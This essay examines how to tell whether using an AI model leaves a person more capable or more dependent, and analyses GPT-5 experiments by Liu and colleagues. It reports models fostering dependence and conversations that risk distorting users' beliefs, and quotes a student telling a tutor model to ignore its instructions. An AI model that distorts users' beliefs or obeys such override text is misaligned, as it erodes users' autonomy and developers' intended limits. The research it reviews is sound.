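# Dependence or greater ability: how to judge whether a person is more capable after using an AI model

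## What it means to be more capable after using an AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text and answers questions in ordinary language. People ask such models to explain a letter from the bank, write code or summarise a medical study, and the answers are often good. A good answer does not necessarily leave the person who asked more capable afterwards. Researchers were studying whether tools make their users more capable long before language models existed. Educational psychologists studied calculators and word processors, and engineers studied the automatic controls that pilots and ships' crews use.

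Suppose a newspaper runs a headline that a drug "halves the risk" of a disease. In the trial, 2 in every 1,000 people without the drug fell ill, compared with 1 in every 1,000 who took it. Two readers, Colin and Ruth, each ask a model about the headline. Colin asks whether the drug works, is correctly told that it does, and asks nothing more.

Ruth asks more, and leaves able to do several things on her own. She can explain why halving the risk here means a fall of 0.1 percentage points (from 0.2% to 0.1%), so about 1,000 people would have to take the drug for one of them to avoid the disease. She can find the trial and check whether its figures match the headline. She can also decide whether to ask her doctor about the drug, given her own risk and the side effects. A month later she reads the same claim in a headline about another drug, which cuts a risk from 200 in 1,000 to 100 in 1,000.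 Ruth can see that this halving prevents a hundred times as many cases among the same number of people. Psychologists use the term *transfer* for applying what one has learned to a case that differs from the one studied.

The model's answers to Colin may have been as accurate as its answers to Ruth, so grading the answers would not reveal the difference between the two people.

### Three quantities

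*Aided performance* is how well a person does a task while the model is available. *Unaided performance* is how well the same person does a comparable task without it. A third quantity is how well the person would have done unaided had they never used the model. Researchers can't observe this directly, because the same person can't both use the model and never have used it, so they have to estimate it from other people who went without.

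Suppose someone tests both readers on sets of ten health headlines (the scores are invented):

| | Before | With the model | Afterwards, without it | Had they never used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Colin | 3 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The last column shows 5 rather than 3 because in that scenario both of them spend the time puzzling over headlines alone and learn something from it.

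Ruth and Colin have identical aided scores, so you can't tell them apart by looking only at work done with the model. The comparison that matters is between each person's score afterwards and the figure in the last column. Ruth scored two points above that figure, and Colin scored one point below it.

To judge whether using a model has harmed someone's ability, their unaided score afterwards (U) should be compared with the score they would have had if they had never used it (N). Colin scored 3 before using the model, 9 with it and 4 afterwards, and would have reached 5 by himself. He appears to have improved if his score afterwards is compared with his score before, although he is one point below where he would have been without the model. If it is compared with his score with the model, he appears to have lost five points, but four of those are only the model's help going away. If A is the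 aided score, then A − U = (A − N) + (N − U), where A − N is the help and N − U is the harm. The drop when the model is removed combines the two, so someone with A = 9 and U = N = 5 falls by four points without losing any ability.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found Colin's pattern in real people. Participants with access to GPT-5 outscored a control group while they had the model, but scored lower than the control group once they lost access.

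### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) made much of this clear about classroom computers in *Partners in Cognition*. They distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with the machine, from effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. In the notation above, A − N is an effect *with* the technology and U − N is an effect *of* it.

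Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1992), in *Coparticipando en el conocimiento*, the Spanish version of their article, use a skilled abacus user to illustrate two ways a tool can make someone more capable. She calculates better with the abacus, and she may also come to calculate better without it because she has learned to do the procedure in her head. Salomon (1998), in *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, later illustrated the same distinction with a metronome. A pianist can keep better time while it ticks, or can come away with a better sense of rhythm.

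Doing better work with a tool does not automatically make a person more capable afterward. Salomon and colleagues reviewed studies of computers in teaching and found that some reported skills carrying over to other work while others found no lasting effect. They attributed the difference to whether students deliberately drew a general procedure out of the particular task, which people seldom do in ordinary use. They also cited a 1988 dissertation by Rachel Mintz, in which students who reported more effort tended to get better results on a fully interactive ecology simulator, while initial ability was the better predictor on a non-interactive one. Chat models are highly interactive, so the user's own effort might matter a lot with them too. But this extrapolates from 1980s software, and a correlation with self-reported effort is fairly weak evidence for it.

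A tool changes a person's mental work through *cognitive offloading*, which means using something outside the head, such as a note or a model, to reduce that work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it a little more broadly, as physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding, which includes tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture as well as setting a reminder on a phone. Offloading is neither good nor bad in itself. Ruth offloaded finding the baseline figure and did the comparison herself, while Colin offloaded the comparison as well.

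Perkins (1993), in *Person-plus*, raises a serious objection to testing people without their tools. If a student has a well-organised notebook on medieval history and can easily get at the notes, Perkins argues, it hardly matters whether the knowledge is in the notebook or in the student's head. On this view, ability belongs to the person and their surroundings together, so schools that test people with almost no outside support are testing for a situation that rarely occurs in adult life. An engineer designing a bridge, for example, has tables, drawings, software and colleagues.

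Salomon and colleagues saw the appeal of judging a person and a tool by their joint performance, but they also saw a problem. As machines improve, a good joint result can hide how little the person contributes, as with a novice doctor who does little more than enter data into a diagnostic system. They argued for continuing to assess the person alone because intelligent tools were not yet as common as pencil and paper, and because people would still face many questions without a tool at hand. Now that language models are available on smartphones, the first reason is much weaker and the second is somewhat weaker.

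Perkins's own chapter offers a better reason to care what Colin knows, even for someone who cares only about what Colin and the model achieve together. Perkins uses the term "fingertip effect" for the belief that people will make good use of a support simply because it is within reach. He thinks the evidence is against this belief: students who got word processors mostly corrected spelling and grammar and left the structure of their essays alone. Similarly, Colin could have learned the baseline risk with one question, but he did not know to ask what the risk had been halved from. A model may give the figure unasked, but Colin would be lucky if it did.

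### Reliance, dependence and related terms

Writers in this field use the same few words in different ways, and some of the differences matter for what a study can show.

*Reliance* is acting on a model's output, which can be justified. A cook who sets the oven to the temperature in a model's recipe is relying on the model, whether or not she trusts it. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, distinguishes this behaviour from trust, an attitude that influences it. Other things influence reliance too, such as being short of time.

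*Overreliance*, in the narrow sense, is accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, all from a language model. The paper's own definition also covers handing over decisions that one ought to keep. The narrow sense is useful because a researcher can test for it by planting an error in the model's output.

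People can also rely on automation too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of paper-mill operators who undermined the benefits of automated controllers by rejecting them. Getting someone to rely less on a model is therefore not an improvement by itself.

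*Dependence* is a state in which a person without the model is less able or less willing to do the task than they would have been had they never used it. In the notation above, U is less than N. Suppose an office worker has a model write all her spreadsheet formulas. The formulas are always right, so she has never overrelied by accepting a wrong one. But she is dependent, because during an outage she cannot write a formula that she would have learned to write by now without the model. A traveller who consults a model once about visa rules, gets a wrong answer and finds out at the border has overrelied but is not dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a similar distinction between single failures of judgement and overdependence, a pattern of letting a system replace one's own judgement and learning, and they note that each can occur without the other.

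Not everyone separates over-reliance from dependence. *Brainrot* defines over-reliance as excessive dependence. de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, use "dependence" for building a tool into one's routine because it is useful, and say that this is not inherently a problem. They surveyed 119 software practitioners about using language models in general at work, and most described this kind of dependence. Such routine use may or may not come with a loss of ability, and a survey of people's experiences cannot show which. The survey also reports patterns "consistent with overreliance", mainly people turning to a model before documentation or colleagues while still verifying its output. In the narrow sense of the terms, this is reliance rather than over-reliance, and possibly careful reliance.

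A person may also be content to depend on a tool. Few people mind being slow at mental arithmetic when they have calculators. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this loss seems tolerable because calculators are highly reliable, mental arithmetic is a narrow skill and mistakes usually do little harm. They argue that language models don't meet these conditions, because the models are less reliable and people need the skills at stake, such as critical reasoning, everywhere else. Another test is *reflective endorsement*, or whether a person would approve of their own reliance if they knew the facts and thought it over. The office worker might well approve of relying on the model for formulas, but Colin might not approve once he learned how small the benefit was.

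*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less carefully because it usually works. For example, a manager checks the first dozen model-written meeting summaries against her notes, finds them accurate and stops checking. Lee and See describe a more serious case, in which the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, so laziness is a poor explanation for many such cases.

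*Automation bias* is using an automated recommendation in place of one's own search and judgement. For example, a man with a rash accepts a model's diagnosis without reading the leaflet that came with his new tablets, which lists rashes as a side effect. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, explain that wrong advice exposes automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. If a model gave Colin a baseline of 2 in 100 and he repeated it without looking it up, that would be automation bias. If a model that normally listed side effects left them out one day and he failed to notice, that would be complacency. Automation bias also differs from overreliance, because a person can skip their own search and happen to receive a correct answer.

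*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Someone who was quick at mental arithmetic in school, for example, may have lost the skill by using a calculator since. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, a paper on how doctors and AI systems work together, lists deskilling with two other routes to dependence. Never-skilling is failing to develop a skill because the AI does the work that would have built it, and the office worker with her formulas is probably a case of it. Mis-skilling is learning a distorted version of a skill from wrong output. A before-and-after test will miss never-skilling because the person's score never falls, so only the comparison with N reveals it.

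### Restored agency

*Restored agency*, the good outcome, means that after a person stops using the model, they can explain, check and act on the matter better than if they had never used it. The term is a description and not an established scale, so anyone who applies it has to choose the tasks and decide what counts as passing. The word "restored" can mislead, because the person need not have had the ability before. Ruth qualifies even if she had never known the difference between a relative and an absolute fall in risk, because the standard is what she could have done without the model.

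Explaining means Ruth can tell a friend, without looking at a screen, why this halving amounts to one person in a thousand. Checking means she can find the trial, compare its figures with the headline, and catch the error if the model had given her 2 in 100. Acting means she can decide whether to see her doctor about the drug, and a decision not to go counts if she can explain it.

Each sign can appear without the others. A pharmacy student might explain the arithmetic perfectly but never open the trial, and an anxious reader might do both and still be unable to decide. A person can also show all three signs without the model having contributed to them. An epidemiologist, for example, could have done everything on the list before she asked the model. Colin also acts if he asks his doctor for the drug, and it may be the right drug for him, but he could not say what fact about it would have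 stopped him from asking.

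## Choosing which abilities the person should keep

The example of the health headlines relied on the assumption that people should be able to read them critically on their own. Most abilities matter less than that. A man who never learns how to convert American cups into grams because he always asks a model is dependent in the strict sense, but hardly anyone would count this against the model. To judge whether a person is worse off, an evaluator therefore has to decide which losses matter before testing for them, and there are several quite different ways to decide.

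### Asking what the person would approve of

The simplest answer is to let the person choose. Anthropic largely does this in *Claude's Constitution*, a document first published in January 2026 on how it wants its Claude models to behave. The document accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for code and might not want to learn how to write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can otherwise reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest.

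This standard has a lot in its favour. One person may find spreadsheet formulas a chore while another wants to build a career on them, so an outsider's list of essential skills will be wrong for many people. The standard also requires more than the person being satisfied. Anthropic warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests while harming them in the long term, and it doesn't want Claude to foster that kind of reliance. But it also considers paternalism and moralising disrespectful. For example, someone who needs a working script late at night has good reason to be annoyed if they get a lesson on loops instead.

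The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a comparable document, tells the model to consider how to help users reach their long-term goals, but not to pursue goals that their instructions neither state nor imply. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the model should assume that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization". OpenAI is firmer about personal decisions, which the model should help users work through rather than make for them. If a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, a good answer asks when the user's feelings began to change, and a bad one tells the user to leave him. Neither users nor developers can override this rule, but they can change the default for whether a request for code gets an explanation or only the code.

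OpenAI gives its strictest protection to decisions about one's own life and to relationships with other people, while Anthropic applies the same test of endorsement to both code and emotional support. OpenAI has since revised its document, adding principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and a section on being clear about capabilities and limits in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The models may not behave as either company intends.

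OpenAI also gives an example in which the developer, rather than the user, in effect chooses which ability the user should gain. The developer sets up a maths tutor for a ninth-grade student, aged about 14, and instructs the model to give hints but not solutions. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints because the developer's instructions outrank the student's. The student might well approve as an adult, but the rule doesn't depend on that.

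The main objection to relying on endorsement is that people come to endorse whatever they are used to. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the related problem of people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose the office worker with the spreadsheet formulas said at the start that she wanted to understand the department's budget, and says two years later that she is happy not to. She may have found out that the formulas are dull and that the model gets them right, which are good reasons that she didn't have before. Or she may find it more comfortable not to want to learn them, because that would now take forty evenings. That second reason results from her dependence, so it can't do much to justify that dependence.

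Some evidence suggests that people's approval can mislead. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude models and found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted later regretted it, and said things like "it wasn't me".

I don't think this counts against reflective endorsement, because a thumbs-up is a quick reaction and the regret came from people who had reconsidered. If anything, it supports Anthropic's distinction between what people like at the time and what they approve of later. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to someone else.

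Still, the office worker's contentment is weak evidence by itself. It would be better to ask her what she wants before she starts using the model, ask again later, and look for the reason if her answers differ. She should also know how well she does without the model and how well similar people who learned the formulas do. This won't work perfectly for someone who has never had the skill, because she can't know what having it would be like. People who had the skill and gave it up can judge better, although they may also have adapted to being without it.

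The choice is harder when losing an ability could harm other people. A structural engineer might be content to have lost the ability to notice an implausible load figure, but the people who cross her bridge also depend on that ability, so her approval isn't enough to settle whether the loss is acceptable.

### Losing a skill without becoming disempowered

Sharma and colleagues offer a standard that depends less on the person's opinion of their own reliance. They call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill counts as disempowering only if the person needs it to avoid one of these problems. They give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS. The loss is harmless because the person still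 knows where they are and can still go where they want.

They illustrate the three kinds of harm with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above the environment when that isn't what she believes. Or she might be short of time and have the model draft her public comment, which might misstate her position.

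In the third case she hasn't lost any ability, because she could still have written the comment herself. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. They treat deference the same way: children defer to their parents and some adults choose to defer to others, and this disempowers them only if it distorts what they believe, value or do.

This is a good way to dismiss many trivial worries. Nobody needs to convert cups to grams without help to see the world accurately. It also explains why losing a fairly small skill can matter. If the woman in the example can't tell that the draft misstates her view, she will send a comment she doesn't agree with, however well she used to write.

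But the GPS example holds only while the GPS works. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which took its position from GPS, drifted off course for a day after the receiver lost the satellite signal and the crew didn't notice. During that time, a skill that had seemed dispensable would have helped the crew perceive their situation accurately. The definition therefore gives different answers for the same crew depending on whether the receiver is working. So the question should be whether the person needs the skill across the situations they are likely to meet, including those where the tool is missing or wrong.

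The crew could have found the error by comparing the GPS position with the ship's second radio-navigation receiver, which takes much less training than navigating by the stars with a sextant. I think the same holds for many uses of language models. The skill worth keeping is often the ability to notice when the model has gone wrong, which is a smaller skill than the one the model replaced. The woman with the public comment can let the model write it, but she needs to read it and recognise whether it says what she thinks.

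The definition is also hard to apply to skills that people value for their own sake. Suppose a man used to write his own letters to his grandchildren and now has a model write them. The letters are accurate, and he agrees with every sentence. Whether he has lost anything depends on whether he cared about writing them himself, which only he can judge. Sharma and colleagues would probably accept this, since they hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, but it means that their standard also depends on the person's own judgement.

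### Treating the tool as part of the person

A more radical answer is that the person has lost nothing, because the tool has become part of their mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for this in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using the example of two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address in it and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that Otto therefore believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

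Clark and Chalmers go further than Perkins, who argues that it hardly matters whether a student's knowledge is in the head or in the notes. If Clark and Chalmers are right, taking away Otto's notebook and calling what remains his real ability is a mistake, like judging Inga's ability by testing her after an injury to her memory. Unaided performance would then be the wrong measure for anyone who relies on a model the way Otto relies on his notebook.

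Clark and Chalmers don't think that every tool qualifies. In Otto's case, they point to four features:

- The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

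They were unsure whether the fourth feature is necessary.

A language model on a phone can have the first feature for a heavy user. It also seems to have the second, but the company that runs the model can change that. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still reach the models through OpenAI's programming interface, but ordinary ChatGPT users could no longer choose them. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations automatically continued on newer models. Someone who relied on GPT-5.1 as Otto relies on his notebook would then have been getting answers from a different model.

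A model can also change while keeping its name. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI unintentionally reduced the "Extended" thinking setting of GPT-5.2, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and didn't restore it until 4 February. In that period it also deliberately changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, a related model. These changes may have been small for most users, but Otto's notebook doesn't change unless he writes in it.

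Defenders of the extended mind can reasonably reply that notebooks get lost and brains fail too, and that Clark and Chalmers never required perfect availability. Someone who relies on a calculator also doesn't need one particular calculator. If a user only needs some competent model, replacing GPT-4o with a newer one takes nothing important away. This seems right for converting units or fixing grammar. It is less convincing for someone who has spent a year learning where one model tends to go wrong, because much of that knowledge may not carry over to the next.

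A person can also avoid losing access to a model if its provider withdraws it by running the model on their own computer. In August 2025, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for people to run and customise on their own equipment. A copy run this way stays the same until its owner changes it.

Owning the model doesn't help with the other two features, and I think those are the bigger problem. Otto can reasonably accept what is in his notebook automatically because he wrote it himself. A model writes new sentences that its user has never seen, and accepting those automatically is automation bias. So the more automatically a user trusts the model, as Otto trusts his notebook, the more reason there is to worry, unless the user has good grounds for thinking the model reliable on that subject. A file of notes that a person made with a model's help and then checked is much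 more like Otto's notebook than the model is.

Plato gave the classic argument on the other side in the *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered the art of writing to an Egyptian king, Thamus, as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that it would make people forgetful, because they would trust marks outside themselves and stop exercising their memories. He added that they would seem to know a great deal while mostly knowing nothing. Socrates also complains that a written text only repeats the same thing when you question it.

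People memorised less once they had writing, but they gained libraries, and we know about Socrates' complaint only because Plato wrote it down. This is a fair answer to his worry about memory, but not to his worry that readers would only seem wise. Colin fits the second worry quite well, since he might sound informed at dinner but couldn't answer a follow-up question. Socrates also complained that books can't answer questions. That applies much less to language models, and Ruth used one in roughly the way he wanted people to use conversation. The *Phaedrus* is therefore better read as an argument for keeping the ability to question what one is told than for keeping everything in one's head.

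### Skills for supervising and for learning more

Some skills matter mainly because of what they protect or lead to. Someone who gives up the ability to judge a model's work also loses a way to find out whether she should still rely on it. Her approval of that reliance is then a less reliable sign that it is a good idea, because she can no longer see the mistakes that might change her mind.

Taken literally, this would require everyone to keep every skill, since any task a person hands over could go wrong. Anthropic takes a more moderate view in its passage on epistemic autonomy, which roughly means people's ability to form their own beliefs well. People reasonably depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia even when they can't easily verify what they learn from it. Anthropic asks that the source be reliable and that people's trust respond to how reliable it is. It is also concerned that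 Claude talks to so many people that it could make them excessively dependent on AI, or make their views more alike, on a scale that no single adviser could.

On this view, a person needs some way to find out when to stop trusting the model, even if they couldn't reproduce its answer. For example, a shop owner who can't read Korean might have a model translate a contract. She can pay a translator to check two clauses, or notice that the translated price is ten times what she agreed to. How much she should check depends on how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do and whether anyone else would catch it.

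I think individual checking will probably matter less for general facts as models improve. An amateur who checks a very accurate model may introduce more mistakes than she removes, and a professional body could test models far more thoroughly than she can. But while that body can measure how often a model is right about drug interactions, it can't know that a particular user forgot to mention her blood-pressure tablets. The user has to know that the tablets might matter, or her doctor has to ask about them.

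Being formally in charge isn't enough either, because a person can approve a model's actions without supervising them. OpenAI notes that a model which keeps asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything.

Other skills matter because later learning builds on them. In OpenAI's tutoring example, a student has to find the dimensions of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. Learning to turn that description into the equation w(w + 3) = 40 is more useful than getting the answer, 5 metres by 8, because the student will have to do the same thing with speeds, prices and forces later on. A calculator that solved the equation after the student had written it would probably do much less harm than a model that wrote it for them.

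People too readily claim that a skill is a foundation for others. Schools used to teach pupils to multiply large numbers with printed tables of logarithms, but students now learn what a logarithm is without using the tables. Even if teachers have long treated a skill as a foundation, it is one only if people who skip it do worse at the later material than similar people who learned it.

### Five questions, and three people

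None of these answers is enough by itself, but they fit together reasonably well if one asks about them in this order:

1. Does the person need the skill to see their situation accurately, to work out what they care about, or to act on it?
2. If the model were wrong, would the person or someone else notice before it did serious harm?
3. Does the person want or need to learn something that builds on this skill?
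4. What would happen if the model changed or disappeared next month?
5. Knowing all this, would the person approve of letting the skill go, and would they have said so before they started?

The question about approval comes last because people need the other answers to reflect properly on their reliance. Even if one of those answers is worrying, an adult who alone bears the risk can still decide to let a skill go. The decision isn't only theirs if others would be harmed, as with the engineer and her bridge.

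Consider a tourist who spends a week in Lisbon and uses a model to translate menus and signs. She doesn't need Portuguese to see her situation accurately or to get what she wants, and a wrong translation usually just means she gets a dish she didn't expect. If she has a serious shellfish allergy, though, a wrong translation could put her in hospital, and her phone could run out of battery, so she should carry a card about her allergy that a Portuguese speaker has checked. She doesn't plan to learn the language and would approve of not learning it, so a test doesn't need to check anything else. If she were moving to Lisbon in the autumn, the answer to the third question would be different, and reading everything through the model for a week might slow her learning.

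By contrast, a trainee programmer who has a model write most of his code can probably stop memorizing the exact names of commands, since he can look them up. But he needs to be able to read code, predict what it will do and find out why it does something else, because otherwise he can't tell when the model's code is wrong. A senior colleague may catch some of the mistakes, but the trainee is supposed to learn to do that job himself. Customers who use the software also bear part of the risk.

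His approval is hard to interpret, because under a deadline he may be glad of any code that runs. What he said when he took the job is better evidence. If he said he wanted to learn to program, Anthropic's standard for acceptable reliance also changes. His employer has a say too, much like whoever set up the maths tutor.

The third person is a patient with early prostate cancer who is choosing between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. He needs to be able to describe the options, say roughly what each might do to him, and decide whether he is more afraid of the side effects or of leaving the cancer untreated. He doesn't need to be able to interpret his own biopsy, and his doctors can correct a false statement from the model about it if he repeats it to them.

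Nobody else can decide which of those he fears more, and if a model decides for him, he has lost something that Sharma and colleagues would count. Similarly, under OpenAI's rule for medical questions, the model should give people information but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional could better provide. The third and fourth questions matter little to him, since he will probably make this choice only once and can wait a day if the model is unavailable. They would matter a great deal to a patient with type 1 diabetes, who will adjust insulin doses for the rest of her life and can't put off a dose until a model is available again.

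## Comparing people who used the model with people who did not

Suppose an evaluator has decided that a trainee programmer should be able to find out why his code fails. To judge how using a model affected that ability, she has to estimate how well he would have done without it. She has to base that estimate on other people who did not use it, and its accuracy depends on how closely they match him.

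Trainees who happen not to use a model are usually a bad match for those who do. Trainees who find the work hard may ask the model for the most help, which would make it look harmful even if it had no effect. Or the keenest trainees may be the first to try it, which would make it look better than it is. You can't tell from the two groups' later scores which has happened.

### The procedure and the formula

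A fair comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Test everyone without the model, on the kind of problem that matters.
2. Decide at random, for instance by tossing a coin for each person, who may use the model.
3. Give both groups the same material and the same time to work on it.
4. Take the model away and give both groups the same new problems.
5. Test both groups again after a delay, such as a week.

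The coin toss does most of the work. It doesn't make the two groups identical, but it leaves only chance to separate them in talent, keenness or anything else, and chance matters less as the groups get larger. The researcher can then calculate:

net effect = (after − before, with the model) − (after − before, without it)

All four scores are measured without the model's help, even for the group that had the model. In the invented example, Colin's score rose from 3 to 4 but would have reached 5 without the model, so the net effect is (4 − 3) − (5 − 3) = −1.

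The second bracket lets a researcher separate the model's effect from other causes of a change in scores. People get better with practice and worse when they are tired, and the second test may be harder than the first. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate people who check claims with AI, describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people became less accurate on new items from week to week. The study had no comparison group that went without AI for those four weeks, so the decline might have come from the AI, from boredom or from something else.

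The net effect also depends on what the second group does in the meantime, because it measures the model's effect relative to that activity. The same model can help people more than practising alone but less than reading a textbook, or the reverse.

### Three experiments with GPT-5

Liu and colleagues, who found Colin's pattern in real people, followed much of this procedure. They recruited 1,222 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and ran three experiments in which randomly chosen participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar.

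In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty and then 3 more without the AI. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong and could skip any problem by clicking a button.

The second experiment, with 667 people, added a pretest of three easy fraction problems. It also gave the control group (the people without AI) a sidebar with the worked solutions to the pretest. The sidebar disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw something removed from the screen. The third experiment, with 201 people, tested reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts, for example on whether competitive video gaming is a sport, and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text. They answered one pretest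 question, then five with or without GPT-5, depending on their group, and then three alone.

On the final problems, which everyone did without AI, the results were:

| | Solved, control group | Solved, AI group | d | Skipped, control group | Skipped, AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 73% | 57% | −0.42 | 11% | 20% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 7% | 10% |
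| Experiment 3, reading | 89% | 76% | −0.42 | 1% | 8% |

The column headed d gives Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. It lets researchers compare tests with different scales. In experiment 1, the averages were 16 percentage points apart and the standard deviation was about 38 points, so d is −16/38, or −0.42. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the control group would then score higher than a random member of the AI group about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. With a d of −0.19, the figure is about 55%.

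In all three experiments, the difference in solve rates is larger than chance would easily produce. The same is true of skip rates in the first and third experiments, but not in the second, where a gap at least that large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the AI had no effect on skipping.

### Weaker people who stayed in one group only

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their Experiment 1. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, they removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But the AI group had GPT-5 for those problems, so a person who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying its answers, while the same person in the control group would fail and be left out of the analysis.

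The rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 41 of the 163 in the control group (25%). Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but they no longer were after people were removed at such different rates.

A rough calculation shows how much this could have distorted the result. If 25% of the AI group should also have been excluded, that is about 48 people, and about 42 of them stayed in. If all 42 got every final problem wrong, the other 143 people in the AI group averaged about 74%, practically the same as the control group's 73%, and GPT-5 had no effect. This is an extreme case, because some of the 42 would surely have solved something, and one of the final problems was a simple division. Still, experiment 1 can't show by itself that GPT-5 did any harm. The skip rates have the same problem, since someone who skipped nearly everything would have been kept in the AI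 group but excluded from the control group.

Experiment 2 fixed this by excluding people based on pretest scores, which were recorded before either group had any help. The attention check and the pretest removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group, and the effect on solve rates was less than half as large. Selection probably explains much of that drop, although the pretest and the control group's new sidebar might have contributed.

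More people may also drop out of one group than the other, which no exclusion rule can control. The AI group was larger in all three experiments, with 644 people in total against 578. Assigning people by coin flip would produce a gap at least that big about 6% of the time, so it may well be luck, but it would also occur if more people in the control group got bored and quit before the end. Liu and colleagues also looked separately at the people in experiment 2 who had solved all three pretest problems, and the control group still did better, by 85% to 78%. The head counts for this check are off by a few people, which is unlikely to matter much. In experiment 3, where the exclusions were slightly uneven, they dropped the two worst scorers from the AI group, and the difference in results barely changed.

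### Applying the formula to experiment 2

The percentages in the table compare the groups only after the AI group lost access to the AI. Experiment 2 had a pretest, so we can calculate the full net effect. The control group rose from about 76% on the pretest to 77% on the final problems, while the AI group fell from about 74% to 71%. The net effect is therefore between −4 and −5 points, a little smaller than the 6-point gap at the end, because the AI group happened to start slightly behind.

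Judging from the spread of scores in the paper, the uncertainty around that figure runs from about −10 points to +1, so it doesn't quite rule out zero, although the simpler comparison of final scores does. The difference arises because a pretest of three easy problems is a noisy measure of ability, and subtracting it adds its noise to the result. A longer pretest would help, as would a statistical adjustment that weights the pretest according to how well it predicts the final score. The evidence from experiment 2 favours a small harm but isn't strong enough to settle the matter.

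Another weakness of the test is that, in both fraction experiments, one of the three final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared while the AI group had GPT-5. People in the control group had worked on it themselves, and some may have remembered it. New problems would have tested transfer better.

### What people did with the AI

At the end of experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used it. Most said they had mainly asked for answers. The scores below are for solve rates, and the pretest column comes from subtracting the change from the final score:

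| | People | Pretest | Final problems | Change | Change minus control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 277 | 76% | 77% | +1 | |
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 75% | 65% | −10 | −11 |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | +5 | +4 |
| Never used the AI | 37 | 78% | 89% | +11 | +10 |

Participants were given the AI or not by coin toss, but those who had it chose how to use it, so they partly sorted themselves into these rows. The bottom row shows a gain of 10 points for the 37 people who never asked GPT-5 anything, which its help can't have caused. These people were probably more determined than the rest, or better at harder fractions than the easy pretest could show. The same kind of sorting could affect the other rows, so the table doesn't establish that asking for answers lowers scores by 11 points or that asking for hints raises them by 4.

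Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in pretest scores between the groups, which they take to suggest similar skill and motivation at the start. That is weak evidence, because the people who never used the AI also had similar pretest scores and still did much better afterwards. The paper does warn that these comparisons aren't necessarily causal. But in an interview for Live Science's *10 minutes is all it takes for AI assistance to erode your motivation* (2026), Grace Liu said the most significant finding was that "people who offload more have higher declines in persistence", a comparison between people who chose how much to offload.

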